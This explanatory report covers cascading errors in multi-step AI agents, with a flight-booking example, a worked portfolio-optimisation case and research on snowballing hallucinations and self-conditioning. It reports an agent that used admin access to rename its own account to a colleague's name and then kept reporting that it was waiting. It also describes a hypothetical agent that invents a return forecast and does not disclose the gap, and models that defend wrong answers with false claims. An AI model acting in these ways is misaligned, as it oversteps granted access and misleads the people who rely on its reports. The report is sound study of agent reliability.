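# Cascading errors in multi-step planning by AI agents

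## What is a cascading error in an AI agent?

A cascading error is an early mistake that makes later steps of a task wrong because those steps rely on it. In an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, the mistake can be as small as one wrong date or one invented number. The agent records it, treats it as fact in later steps, and carries it into calculations, bookings and messages that would otherwise have been correct.

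A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time, by predicting what comes next. It can only write text on its own, but a developer can connect it to tools, which are programs (such as a web browser, a calculator or a booking system) that run when the model writes a request in an agreed format. The text the model can read at a given moment is its context, which includes the user's instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier output. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result, then repeats these steps until the task ends.

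OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to security threats, lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical elements of an agent. A plan here is a list of intended steps that the model writes out as text and can revise later. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "planning" to mean only that people would associate the same output with planning if a human had produced it. They do not claim that the underlying mechanism resembles human thought. A plan matters for the study of errors because it becomes part of the context, and the model reads it at the next step just as it reads a web page or a receipt.

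### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user types, "Book me a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for the annual meeting. I want to arrive the day before it opens." The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts this request and a list of the available tools into the context. The model writes a short plan to find the opening date, book a flight, book a hotel, and update the calendar.

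In the first turn, the model writes out its reasoning that it needs the meeting's opening date before it can search for flights. It then writes an action, which is a request to open the meeting's web page. The harness runs the browser and adds the page's text, which gives the opening date as 14 June, to the context as an observation. The reasoning, action and observation together make one step. In the second step, the context includes the date, and the model searches for flights on 13 June. The full record of an agent's steps in one run is called its trajectory.

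The same loop has a mathematical form. In Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the field, the agent cannot see the true state of the world, $s_t$, and so keeps a belief state, $b_t$, which is its working picture of the situation at step $t$. Given a goal $g$, a single turn runs roughly as follows:

- the agent forms a plan for the next action, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$
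- it turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$
- the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives an observation, $o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)$
- the agent works out its next belief state, $b_{t+1}$, from the old one, $b_t$, together with its updated memory, the action it took, the new observation and any feedback signal from the environment

The old belief state $b_t$ appears in every line, so a false entry in it can affect the plan, the action, the reading of the result and the next belief state, from which the cycle repeats. The true state of the world enters the loop only through the observation and the feedback. If neither is relevant to the false entry, nothing in the loop will remove it.

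### How one wrong date spoils a trip

Suppose instead that the model skips the lookup. It writes in its first line of reasoning that the meeting opens on 14 May, a month before the actual date, and goes straight to the flights.

| Step | What it relies on | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's own statement that the meeting opens on 14 May | Search for flights to Lisbon on 13 May | Six flights, with prices |
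| 2 | The list of flights | Book the cheapest one that lands before evening | A ticket number |
| 3 | The ticket | Book three nights from 13 May at a hotel near the venue | A confirmation |
| 4 | The ticket and the hotel booking | Add the trip to the calendar and email a colleague in Lisbon about dinner on the 13th | The calendar accepts the entry and the email goes out |
| 5 | Everything above | Tell the user that the trip is ready | The task ends |

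Each row after the first is consistent with the rows above it. The flight exists and is the cheapest, and the hotel nights match the ticket. Every tool returns a success message, because a flight search checks whether there are seats on 13 May and has no information about the reason for the trip. A reviewer who compared the hotel booking with the ticket would find that the dates match, but this wouldn't show that they are correct, since both come from the same sentence.

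That sentence is a hallucination, meaning a statement that the model presents as fact without support from its sources or from the world. Lin and colleagues divide hallucinations in language models into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. The invented date is a factuality hallucination. If the user had typed "14 June" and the model had continued with "14 May", that would be a faithfulness hallucination. For agents, the survey uses the word much more broadly, to cover erroneous operations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. That definition covers most of what can go wrong in an agent, so the narrower one is more useful for tracing a mistake to its source.

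A wrong date can also get in without any hallucination. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, distinguishes several origins of error. In a fabrication, the agent asserts something it never observed. In what the paper calls an integration fault, the agent misreads or drops correct information in its input, as when the meeting's page lists last year's dates beside this year's and the agent copies the wrong line. A decision fault is a bad choice made on adequate information. In a specification fault, the instructions were defective from the start and the agent had no way to know, for instance because the user typed the wrong month. Any of these can lead the agent to book the same wrong flight.

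The last case matters for assigning blame. The first mistake in a trajectory is the earliest step that is wrong given the evidence available at that point. An agent that follows a user's mistyped date has not yet made a mistake, but it makes one if it later sees the real date on the meeting's page and books the May flight anyway.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for describing cascading errors long before language models. The terms come from dependable computing, the study of systems whose service people can justifiably trust. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, class faults, errors and failures as the threats to dependability, and Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system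 does not deliver what it was supposed to.

In the Lisbon trip, the fault is the model's unsupported assertion in step 1. The error is the incorrect state that follows, first a false date in the context and then a ticket and a hotel room for the wrong week. The failure occurs when the agent delivers a trip that does not get its user to the meeting. Recovery means completing the task correctly despite an earlier mistake. For example, if the agent opens the hotel's page in step 3, sees a banner that advertises the meeting in June, and changes the flight, the user still gets to the meeting despite the fault and the error. However, Wang and colleagues note that an unauthorized disclosure of information is a safety failure whatever the final answer.

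Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, draws the three terms as a chain that repeats. A fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates and produces a failure, and that failure in turn causes a fault in whatever depends on the part that failed. Read each step of an agent as one such part and the chain describes a cascade fairly exactly. Step 1 delivers a wrong date, and for step 2 that wrong date is a defective input. (The "error" in "cascading error" is the everyday word. It covers the whole chain.)

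Wang and colleagues describe a recorded case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name.

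The fault here was the agent's choice to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The error that caused the lasting damage was its belief that Alex had received the question. Given that belief, it was reasonable for the agent to wait and to keep waiting, which it did 81 times. Evidence that something was wrong appeared twice in its observations, but the agent didn't act on it either time.

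Such a chain can be caught at a checkpoint, a point where a verifier (a program, model or person) tests the work before later steps may rely on it. In the Lisbon run, the obvious place for one is before the agent pays for the ticket. The verifier's job is much easier if the date comes with its provenance, a record of where it came from, because a record such as "the model wrote this without opening a page" already suggests the date may be wrong. Programmers also use "checkpoint" in a different sense, for a saved copy of a program's state, and returning to that copy is a rollback. A rollback would restore the agent's context to the moment before the false date, but it would not undo the payment for the ticket.

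### What does not count

Several mistakes in one run need not form a cascade. Suppose the agent gets the date wrong and also misspells the traveller's surname on the hotel booking. Correcting the date would leave the surname wrong, so neither mistake caused the other. The practical test is whether correcting the earlier mistake would remove the later one. Wang and colleagues record the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure separately from a second, causally independent fault. They also mark each link in a chain as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesized. This is a sensible precaution because a log shows the order of events, but most of the causes have to be inferred.

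An error in an agent's final answer is not a cascading error if no later step relies on it. For example, an agent might book the right flight but type the wrong flight number in its closing message. The classification depends on how many later steps are considered. If a second agent reads the message and orders a taxi to meet the wrong plane, the error has started to cascade.

A deliberate attack is the hardest case to separate, because an attacker can use the same route. If someone altered the meeting's web page to give the May date, the trajectory would look the same from step 2 onwards. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on threats to agents, describes a detection agent that reports harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone planted the alert. Other defence agents trust the alert and automatically shut down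 systems that were never under threat. A separate OWASP risk-scoring guide likewise says that cascading hallucinations may arise by accident or that adversaries may induce them.

Accidental errors and attacks have different origins, so they call for partly different defences. Checking the date against an independent source would help against both, but a filter that looks for malicious instructions would not catch a date that the model made up. Unlike an accidental error, an attack can also use a chosen false value and be repeated until one gets through. From here on, this report covers accidental cascades.

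### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert. A small steering mistake can put the car in a position that the recordings hardly cover, where the program is more likely to make another mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if such a program errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet, its performance over T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as fast as εT², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the shortfall. The Lisbon agent differs slightly from the car because booking a flight for 13 May is as ordinary as booking one for 13 June, so the wrong date doesn't put the agent in an unfamiliar situation. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues named the language-model version "snowballing", in which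 a model hallucinates and then supports the hallucination with further false claims.

Security specialists have since listed cascading errors as a risk. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit-led online community, publishes "Top 10" lists of risks that have become a common baseline for security programs, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. In December 2025 it released a list for agents, whose eighth entry, ASI08, is "Cascading Failures". The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes false signals that passed through automated pipelines with escalating impact, and states that none of the ten risks is theoretical. But it names a case for six of the entries and none for ASI08, so the entry is better evidence that specialists take cascades seriously than that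 they have a collection of documented cases.

Sotiropoulos defines OWASP's entry as covering "a single fault or malicious event", which makes it broader than the travel example because it includes attacks. It is also narrower, because the spread he describes is across interlinked agents. Reid and colleagues likewise describe cascading reliability failures as spreading across a network of agents. But an error can also cascade within a single agent. The Lisbon agent worked alone, and its later steps relied on its earlier ones just as one agent might rely on another.

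The consequences are more serious when the invented fact is a number and the later steps move money. In one hypothetical example, a bank's portfolio agent has no return forecast for an investment, so it makes one up and builds a plan on it. The example's arithmetic lets readers follow the unsupported figure from one step to the next.

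## How can one invented assumption spoil a bank's portfolio plan?

Suppose a bank asks an agent to divide €100 million between cash and two share funds, A and B. The agent works in seven steps. It gathers return forecasts, writes them on an assumption sheet, estimates risk, optimises the portfolio, tests the result against scenarios, writes a memo for the investment committee, and prepares the orders.

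The agent first searches the bank's research files for each fund's expected excess return, which is the average return the bank expects above what cash would earn. It finds 6% a year for fund B but no entry for fund A. The agent could stop and report the gap, but it invents 8% for fund A and carries on. In this illustration, the true figure is 6% for both funds.

Real systems are organized in much the same way. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that plan how an institution should spread its money. Some each forecast the return on one asset class, another estimates how the classes move together, 21 build candidate portfolios, and a final one combines these and writes a memo for the board. The agents pass results along as structured files, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, thinks such agents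 will most plausibly work under human supervision in the near term, so in the illustration a committee reads the memo before any order goes out.

### What each step receives

| Step | What it receives | What it produces | Why it raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather forecasts | Research files with no entry for fund A | 8% for A, 6% for B | 8% is an ordinary figure for a share fund |
| 2. Write the assumption sheet | Two numbers | One row per fund | Both rows are complete, and there is no column for sources |
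| 3. Estimate risk | Past prices of both funds | Volatility of 20% each, correlation of 0.9 | The estimates are right and do not depend on the forecasts |
| 4. Optimise | The sheet and the risk estimates | 114% in A, minus 53% in B, 39% in cash | The solver finds the exact optimum for its inputs |
| 5. Test scenarios | The weights and a set of market falls | An 18% loss if both funds fall by 30% | The correct plan would lose 16% in the same fall |
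| 6. Write the memo | The results of steps 4 and 5 | A recommendation with an expected return of 6.0% above cash | Every figure matches the files |
| 7. Prepare the orders | The weights and the €100 million | Buy €114 million of A, sell €53 million of B short | The orders match the approved plan |

After step 2, nothing on the sheet distinguishes the 6% that came from the bank's researchers from the invented 8%. Step 3 is correct, but it makes the false forecast look more credible because the forecast now appears beside two sound estimates.

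The scenario test should help, but whether it does depends on the scenario. The plan is a large bet that A will do better than B. An equal fall in both funds hardly affects that bet, because the short position in B gains some of what A loses. If A fell by 10% while B stayed flat, the plan would lose 11.4%, compared with 2.6% for the correct plan. But the two funds have nearly always moved together, so scenarios taken from market history may well include few such cases. A sensitivity test, which reruns the optimiser with slightly different forecasts, would expose the problem more directly.

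A person probably wouldn't notice that an 8% excess return is too high, because the plausible range is wide. An article on Advisor.ca, a Canadian site for financial advisers, puts the 95% confidence interval for the excess return on US shares at roughly 3.5% to 12.1%, using data from 1927 to 2010. In a March 2026 run, the methods in Ang and colleagues' system forecast returns on large US companies of 4.0% to 12.5%, including the cash return. An 8% excess return also falls within that range, since adding the 3.7% risk-free rate mentioned in the paper gives 11.7%.

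A language model has a good deal of discretion over such figures even when everything works as intended. In Ang and colleagues' system, a model acting as judge cut the blended forecast for US growth shares from 8.2% to 6.2%, a change of 2 percentage points, which is the same size as the error in the illustration. But the judge had several estimates to work from, while the illustrative agent had none. The judge also had to give written reasons, and a rule kept its answer between the lowest and highest estimates.

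The forecast error would also take a long time to show up in market returns. If fund A's true expected return were 6% instead of 8%, and its volatility were 20%, it would take about 400 years of returns for the average to fall two standard errors below 8%. Comparing A with B is faster because their shared ups and downs cancel, but it still takes about 80 years.

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, the investment professionals' body, warns that an error could spread this way through Ang and colleagues' design. If one agent misreads the policy statement, the post argues, every later agent optimises using wrong assumptions, and by the time the agents vote, they may all treat the error as fact. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consulting firm Deloitte, also list cascading errors among the risks of agents in banking. Both pieces describe what could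 happen, and neither gives a case of a portfolio ruined this way.

### How forecasts become weights

The step that does the damage uses mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It scores each possible portfolio by its expected return, less a charge for risk, and picks the portfolio with the highest score:

$$\max_{w}\; w^\top \mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

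The symbols mean the following.

- $w$ is the list of weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, which are the fractions of the money in each fund. The rest is in cash. A negative weight is a short position, in which the bank borrows units of the fund and sells them, and gains if the price falls.
- $\mu$ is the list of expected excess returns, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The product $w^\top\mu$ is shorthand for $w_A\mu_A + w_B\mu_B$, the expected excess return of the whole portfolio.
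- $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a two-by-two table of risk. On its diagonal are the variances, $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility, or standard deviation, of a fund's yearly return. Here each variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The other two entries are the covariance, $\rho\sigma^2 = 0.9 \times 0.04 = 0.036$.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the funds. It is 1 if they move in lockstep and 0 if their movements have no linear relation.
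- $w^\top\Sigma w$ is the variance of the portfolio. With two funds it equals $\sigma^2(w_A^2 + w_B^2 + 2\rho w_A w_B)$.
- $\lambda$ is the investor's risk aversion, here 3. A larger $\lambda$ means a heavier charge for the same risk.

Conventions differ a little. *Decision-Focused Covariance Hybrid for Portfolio Optimization* (2026), for example, leaves out the one-half, so the same investor's $\lambda$ would be half as large there. It also forbids negative weights, which matters a lot.

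At the best portfolio, no small change in any weight can improve the score. Calculus turns that condition into $\mu - \lambda\Sigma w = 0$, and solving for the weights gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For two funds with equal volatility, the formula for fund A becomes

$$w_A = \frac{\mu_A - \rho\,\mu_B}{\lambda\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}$$

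and the one for B is the same with the letters swapped. It contains the whole problem. When the correlation is high, the top line is close to the difference between the two forecasts, which is a small number and very sensitive to a mistake in either. The bottom line is small too, because $1-\rho^2$ shrinks towards zero, and dividing by a small number makes the result large.

### The same portfolio with a false 8%

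The formula's denominator is $3 \times 0.04 \times 0.19 = 0.0228$. With the correct forecasts, the numerator is $0.06 - 0.9 \times 0.06 = 0.006$ for each fund, so each gets a weight of $0.006/0.0228$, or about 26%. The remaining 47% stays in cash.

With the invented 8%, the top line for fund A becomes $0.08 - 0.054 = 0.026$, more than four times as large as before, and the weight rises to 114%. For fund B it becomes $0.06 - 0.072 = -0.012$, and the weight falls to minus 53%. The forecast for B hasn't changed, but the optimiser sells B short because, on these inputs, doing so cancels most of the risk in A and gives up less return than A brings in.

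The score in the first formula is the risk-adjusted return, which is the certain return above cash that this investor would value as much as the risky portfolio. It allows a fair comparison between plans.

| | Correct plan | Agent's plan, as reported | Agent's plan, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess return | 3.16% | 5.96% | 3.68% |
| Volatility | 10.3% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Charge for risk | 1.58% | 2.98% | 2.98% |
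| Risk-adjusted return | 1.58% | 2.98% | 0.70% |

On €100 million, the agent values its plan at the equivalent of a certain €2.98 million a year, almost twice the €1.58 million that the correct plan would deliver. The agent's plan is actually worth €0.70 million, less than half as much as the correct one. The agent's figure for risk is right. The gap of 2.28 points between the claimed and actual value is the 114% weight multiplied by the 2 points of return that do not exist.

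A sceptical committee member might ask why the agent didn't split the investment evenly. The agent can answer that, by its own calculations, an even split of 26% and 26% has a risk-adjusted return of 2.11%, well below the 2.98% for its plan. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison favours the worse plan because both figures depend on the invented 8%.

Because the funds are so similar, the optimiser treats any false gap between their forecasts as an opportunity, so an error in the other direction would have been just as harmful. If the agent had invented 4% for fund A, the optimiser would have sold A short and put 105% in B. The reported value would again have risen, to 1.93%, and the true value would again have been 0.70%.

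### Why optimisers magnify errors

Investment researchers knew about this weakness long before anyone used language models to plan portfolios. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) called it the major problem with mean-variance optimisation and warned that an unconstrained optimiser can do worse than an equal split across all assets. Michaud (1998) described it more bluntly as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out" in the book *Efficient Asset Management*.

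Every forecast contains some error, and an optimiser selects the assets with the most attractive forecasts. Some of those assets are truly attractive, but others only have forecasts that are too high. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) describes how this selection concentrates weight in the assets whose returns are most overestimated. This happens even when the optimiser works correctly, and solving the problem more precisely makes the effect stronger.

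Broadie showed this effect in a simulation in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*. Broadie gave five imaginary securities true average returns of between 0.6% and 2.2% a month, generated 24 months of random returns from them, and estimated the averages from that short history. The third security had a true average of 1.4% but an estimated average of 4.2%, so an investor seeking the highest return would have put everything into it. Of all the portfolios the optimiser recommended, from cautious to bold, the one with the highest estimated return had the lowest true return. Broadie found this outcome fairly typical of repeated trials. One kind of investor needed about 30 years of monthly data to bring the usual shortfall in return below 0.2 percentage points a month.

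Since those were honest estimates, the agent's 2-point error is not large by the standards of the trade, and a human analyst could easily have made one as big. But anyone can use the 24 months of data behind an estimate to work out how far to trust it. An invented number has no such data behind it, and on the assumption sheet it looks more certain than it should.

Small changes in expected returns can also shift the weights sharply in more ordinary portfolios, with more assets and no short positions. In *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, Best and Grauer (1991) raised the expected return of a single asset by a surprisingly small amount, and half of the securities dropped out of the portfolio. In a similar case from the Advisor.ca article, overstating the return on Canadian shares by half a percentage point led the optimiser to put 45% of the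 money in them, and understating it by half a point cut that to 2%, with all the other inputs correct.

However, Best and Grauer also found that the portfolio's expected return and volatility were virtually unchanged, even though half of the securities had dropped out. Unstable weights are therefore not proof of a large loss, because swapping one asset for another that is nearly the same may make little difference to the investor.

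Forecasts of return do more harm than the other inputs. In 1993 Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba disturbed the means (the expected returns), the variances and the covariances of a set of shares, and measured how much each disturbance cost the investor in cash-equivalent terms, the same kind of measure as the risk-adjusted return above. Ziemba (2003), in *The Stochastic Programming Approach to Asset, Liability, and Wealth Management*, reports how many times more costly one kind of error was than another:

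| Risk tolerance | Means against variances | Means against covariances | Variances against covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| 75 | 21.4 | 56.8 | 2.7 |

Ziemba rounds this to a rule of thumb that errors in means, variances and covariances matter in the ratio 20:2:1. The rule fits the middle row, which Ziemba equates with a risk aversion of 4 and considers typical of pension plans. Compared with errors in variances and covariances, errors in means matter much less than this for a cautious investor and even more for a bold one. The practical advice is to spend money on good estimates of expected return and take variances and covariances from historical data. The agent in the illustration instead measured the risk carefully and made up the expected return.

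The two funds show the same imbalance. Suppose the agent had got both forecasts right but had written a correlation of 0.6 in place of 0.9, an error of one third, just as 8% is one third more than 6%. Each fund would have received 31%, and the true risk-adjusted return would have been 1.52%. That is a loss of about 0.06 points, against 0.88 for the invented forecast. (It is a gentle test, because with equal forecasts the optimiser has no reason to favour either fund.)

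*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) traces the imbalance to a division used when the investor holds no cash and wants the most return per unit of risk. The weights must then add up to 100%, so the optimiser divides $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ by the sum of its entries. Yearly expected returns are small and that sum is often small too, so a modest forecast error becomes a large error in the allocation. For the two funds, the correct weights would be 50% each, but the false 8% would change them to 186% and minus 86%.

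### When the damage is small

The illustration uses a high correlation on purpose. Less similar funds make the same invented 8% far less harmful:

| Correlation | Correct weights | Weights with the false 8% | Correct plan's value | Reported value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 67% and 50% | 3.00% | 4.17% | 2.83% |
| 0.5 | 33% and 33% | 56% and 22% | 2.00% | 2.89% | 1.78% |
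| 0.9 | 26% and 26% | 114% and −53% | 1.58% | 2.98% | 0.70% |

With no correlation, the agent still boasts of a value it cannot deliver, but the investor loses only 0.17 points. Fund B's weight doesn't move at all, since B is no longer a substitute for A. The general formula for the loss from an error of size $\delta$ in one forecast is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}$$

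Because the loss grows with the square of the error, an error of 1 point causes a quarter of the loss that an error of 2 points does. Doubling the risk aversion halves the loss. The loss also depends on whether the other forecast is wrong in the same way. If the agent had overstated both forecasts at 8%, each fund would have received 35%, and the loss would have been 0.18 points rather than 0.88, because the optimiser would have taken too much risk overall without betting one fund against the other.

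An invented return forecast cannot affect methods that ignore return forecasts. One of these is the global minimum-variance portfolio, which has the lowest risk available. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) gives the difficulty of estimating expected returns as a reason to study it. Ang and colleagues' system combines methods that use return forecasts with methods that don't. In the March 2026 run, the five methods that their paper classes as return-optimised together received about a fifth of the final weight, so a false forecast would have had much less influence there than in the illustration, where the whole portfolio comes from one optimiser.

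A ban on short positions helps too. *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) argues that extreme portfolios come less from estimation errors than from leaving realistic constraints out of the problem. If short positions were banned, the optimiser in the example would put 67% in fund A, nothing in B and the rest in cash. The true value would be 1.33%, a loss of 0.25 points.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem remains in a sensibly built portfolio. *Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, accepts that optimisers put too much into assets with overestimated returns, but calls the fear of hypersensitivity a fallacy. It argues that small errors cause large shifts mainly between similar assets, where a shift does little harm. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) adds that optimised portfolios usually beat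 equal weighting, even with naive inputs. It says the studies that found otherwise relied on short samples of past returns, which often gave implausible forecasts.

Michaud (2019) disputes this in a comment on Kritzman's 2006 paper, which used an example of eight countries' share indices with nearly identical returns to argue that the danger was overblown. Michaud treated the example's figures as the truth, simulated five-year histories from them and optimised a portfolio on each. At the middle of three levels of risk aversion, the best possible portfolio scored 3.3, equal weighting scored 3.0 and the optimised portfolios averaged 1.3. Michaud has an interest in this result, since the comment recommends an optimisation method that bears his name. But the result does undercut the claim that mistakes between similar assets are harmless, because many small misjudgements across the eight markets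 together did more harm than intuition suggests.

When a bank uses an agent, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kritzman and colleagues defend optimisation on the condition that the forecasts are plausible and come from adequate data, and the agent's 8% is plausible but comes from no data. Constraints limit the losses such a number can cause, but they also make it harder to notice. Any committee would question a memo that proposes 114% in one fund and a short position in its near twin, whereas 67% in a share fund and 33% in cash looks like an ordinary, rather cautious plan.

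## Why do later steps build on a mistake instead of exposing it?

In the bank illustration, the agent took five more steps after the assumption sheet and never went back to check where the 8% came from. Part of the reason is that a language model continues whatever is in its context, which included the 8% from step 2 onwards. A memo that uses the figure is a more natural continuation than one that retracts it.

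### The 2023 snowballing experiment

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would support a wrong answer with claims it could identify as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the model had to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In the second, it had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, each question listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the model had to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was always impossible. Justifying a wrong answer would require a specific false claim, such as a factorisation that doesn't work or a flight that doesn't exist.

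ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4 both opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. Theoretical results suggest that such models can't settle questions about primes or routes while producing a single word, so the opening was often little better than a guess. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Then came the justification. GPT-4 claimed that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

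The researchers then opened a new session and asked about each false claim separately. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. LLaMA2-70B-chat, added in the later version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, rejected 94%. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. GPT-4 could tell that 13 does not divide 9677 when asked separately, but in the first session it had already answered that 9677 was not prime.

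Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. A false step in the middle of the reasoning now had the same effect that a false opening word had before. These are old models, and the researchers chose questions that would force a guess, so the accuracy figures don't show how well current systems perform. The comparison between sessions remains more useful. It showed that a model could often recognise a false claim once it no longer had the answer that the claim supported.

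### When the history is full of errors

An agent's history can preserve an old mistake and also make new ones more likely, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The context contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

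In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, and in separate tests the models had little trouble with lookup or addition alone. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The researchers also measured turn accuracy, which scores each turn separately and ignores inherited errors. Suppose the correct total is 30 but the model has reported 50, and the next word is worth 12. If the model now reports 62, the turn counts as correct, because 50 + 12 = 62. Turn accuracy fell during a run, whereas it would have stayed level if each turn carried the same small risk of a new error.

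It could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, and chose what share of them would be wrong. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was already lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the history was no longer than before. The researchers call this self-conditioning. (Their paper also has a formula for how long a task a model can finish, but it assumes a constant accuracy per step, which this experiment contradicts.)

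Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of errors in it grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a downside of models' useful ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A history of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and a model that is better at continuing patterns may continue that pattern too.

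Thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before each answer, resisted the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reasoned afresh each time without referring back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not give the same protection.

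Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they prompted the model at every turn to recheck its last total and recompute the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better early on, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while recomputing.

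The second remedy, a shorter context, worked better. Accuracy rose when the context kept only the most recent turns, and it rose more when fewer turns were kept. This suits a running total, because each total depends only on the previous one and a new number. It wouldn't suit the bank's agent, whose orders in step 7 depend on a sheet from step 2. A model with only its last few totals in context also can't detect that they were already wrong when it received them.

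To see whether the effect appears beyond adding numbers, Sinha and colleagues went through annotated failures from three more realistic tests and looked for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These estimates depend on interpreting other people's notes, and the researchers warn that whether a step is correct is subjective in such tasks.

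### Why thinking does not always help

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, got a much less comforting result from thinking models. They gave 11 of them problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either with nothing else in the context or with one or two failed attempts at the same problem. Strong open models had written the attempts, and the prompt told the model to check each one before producing its own solution. Losses of 10 to 20 percentage points were typical. These are the percentages of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament:

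| Model | No attempt in context | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest models' scores fell the least, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell by almost two thirds. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy dropped with each round of revising its own answers, but improved steadily with majority voting over independent answers.

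The models also repeated the kind of error they had read. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and a tree diagram can represent any solution. Cheng and colleagues measured how similar two solutions were by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions that a model wrote after reading a failed attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions it wrote from scratch.

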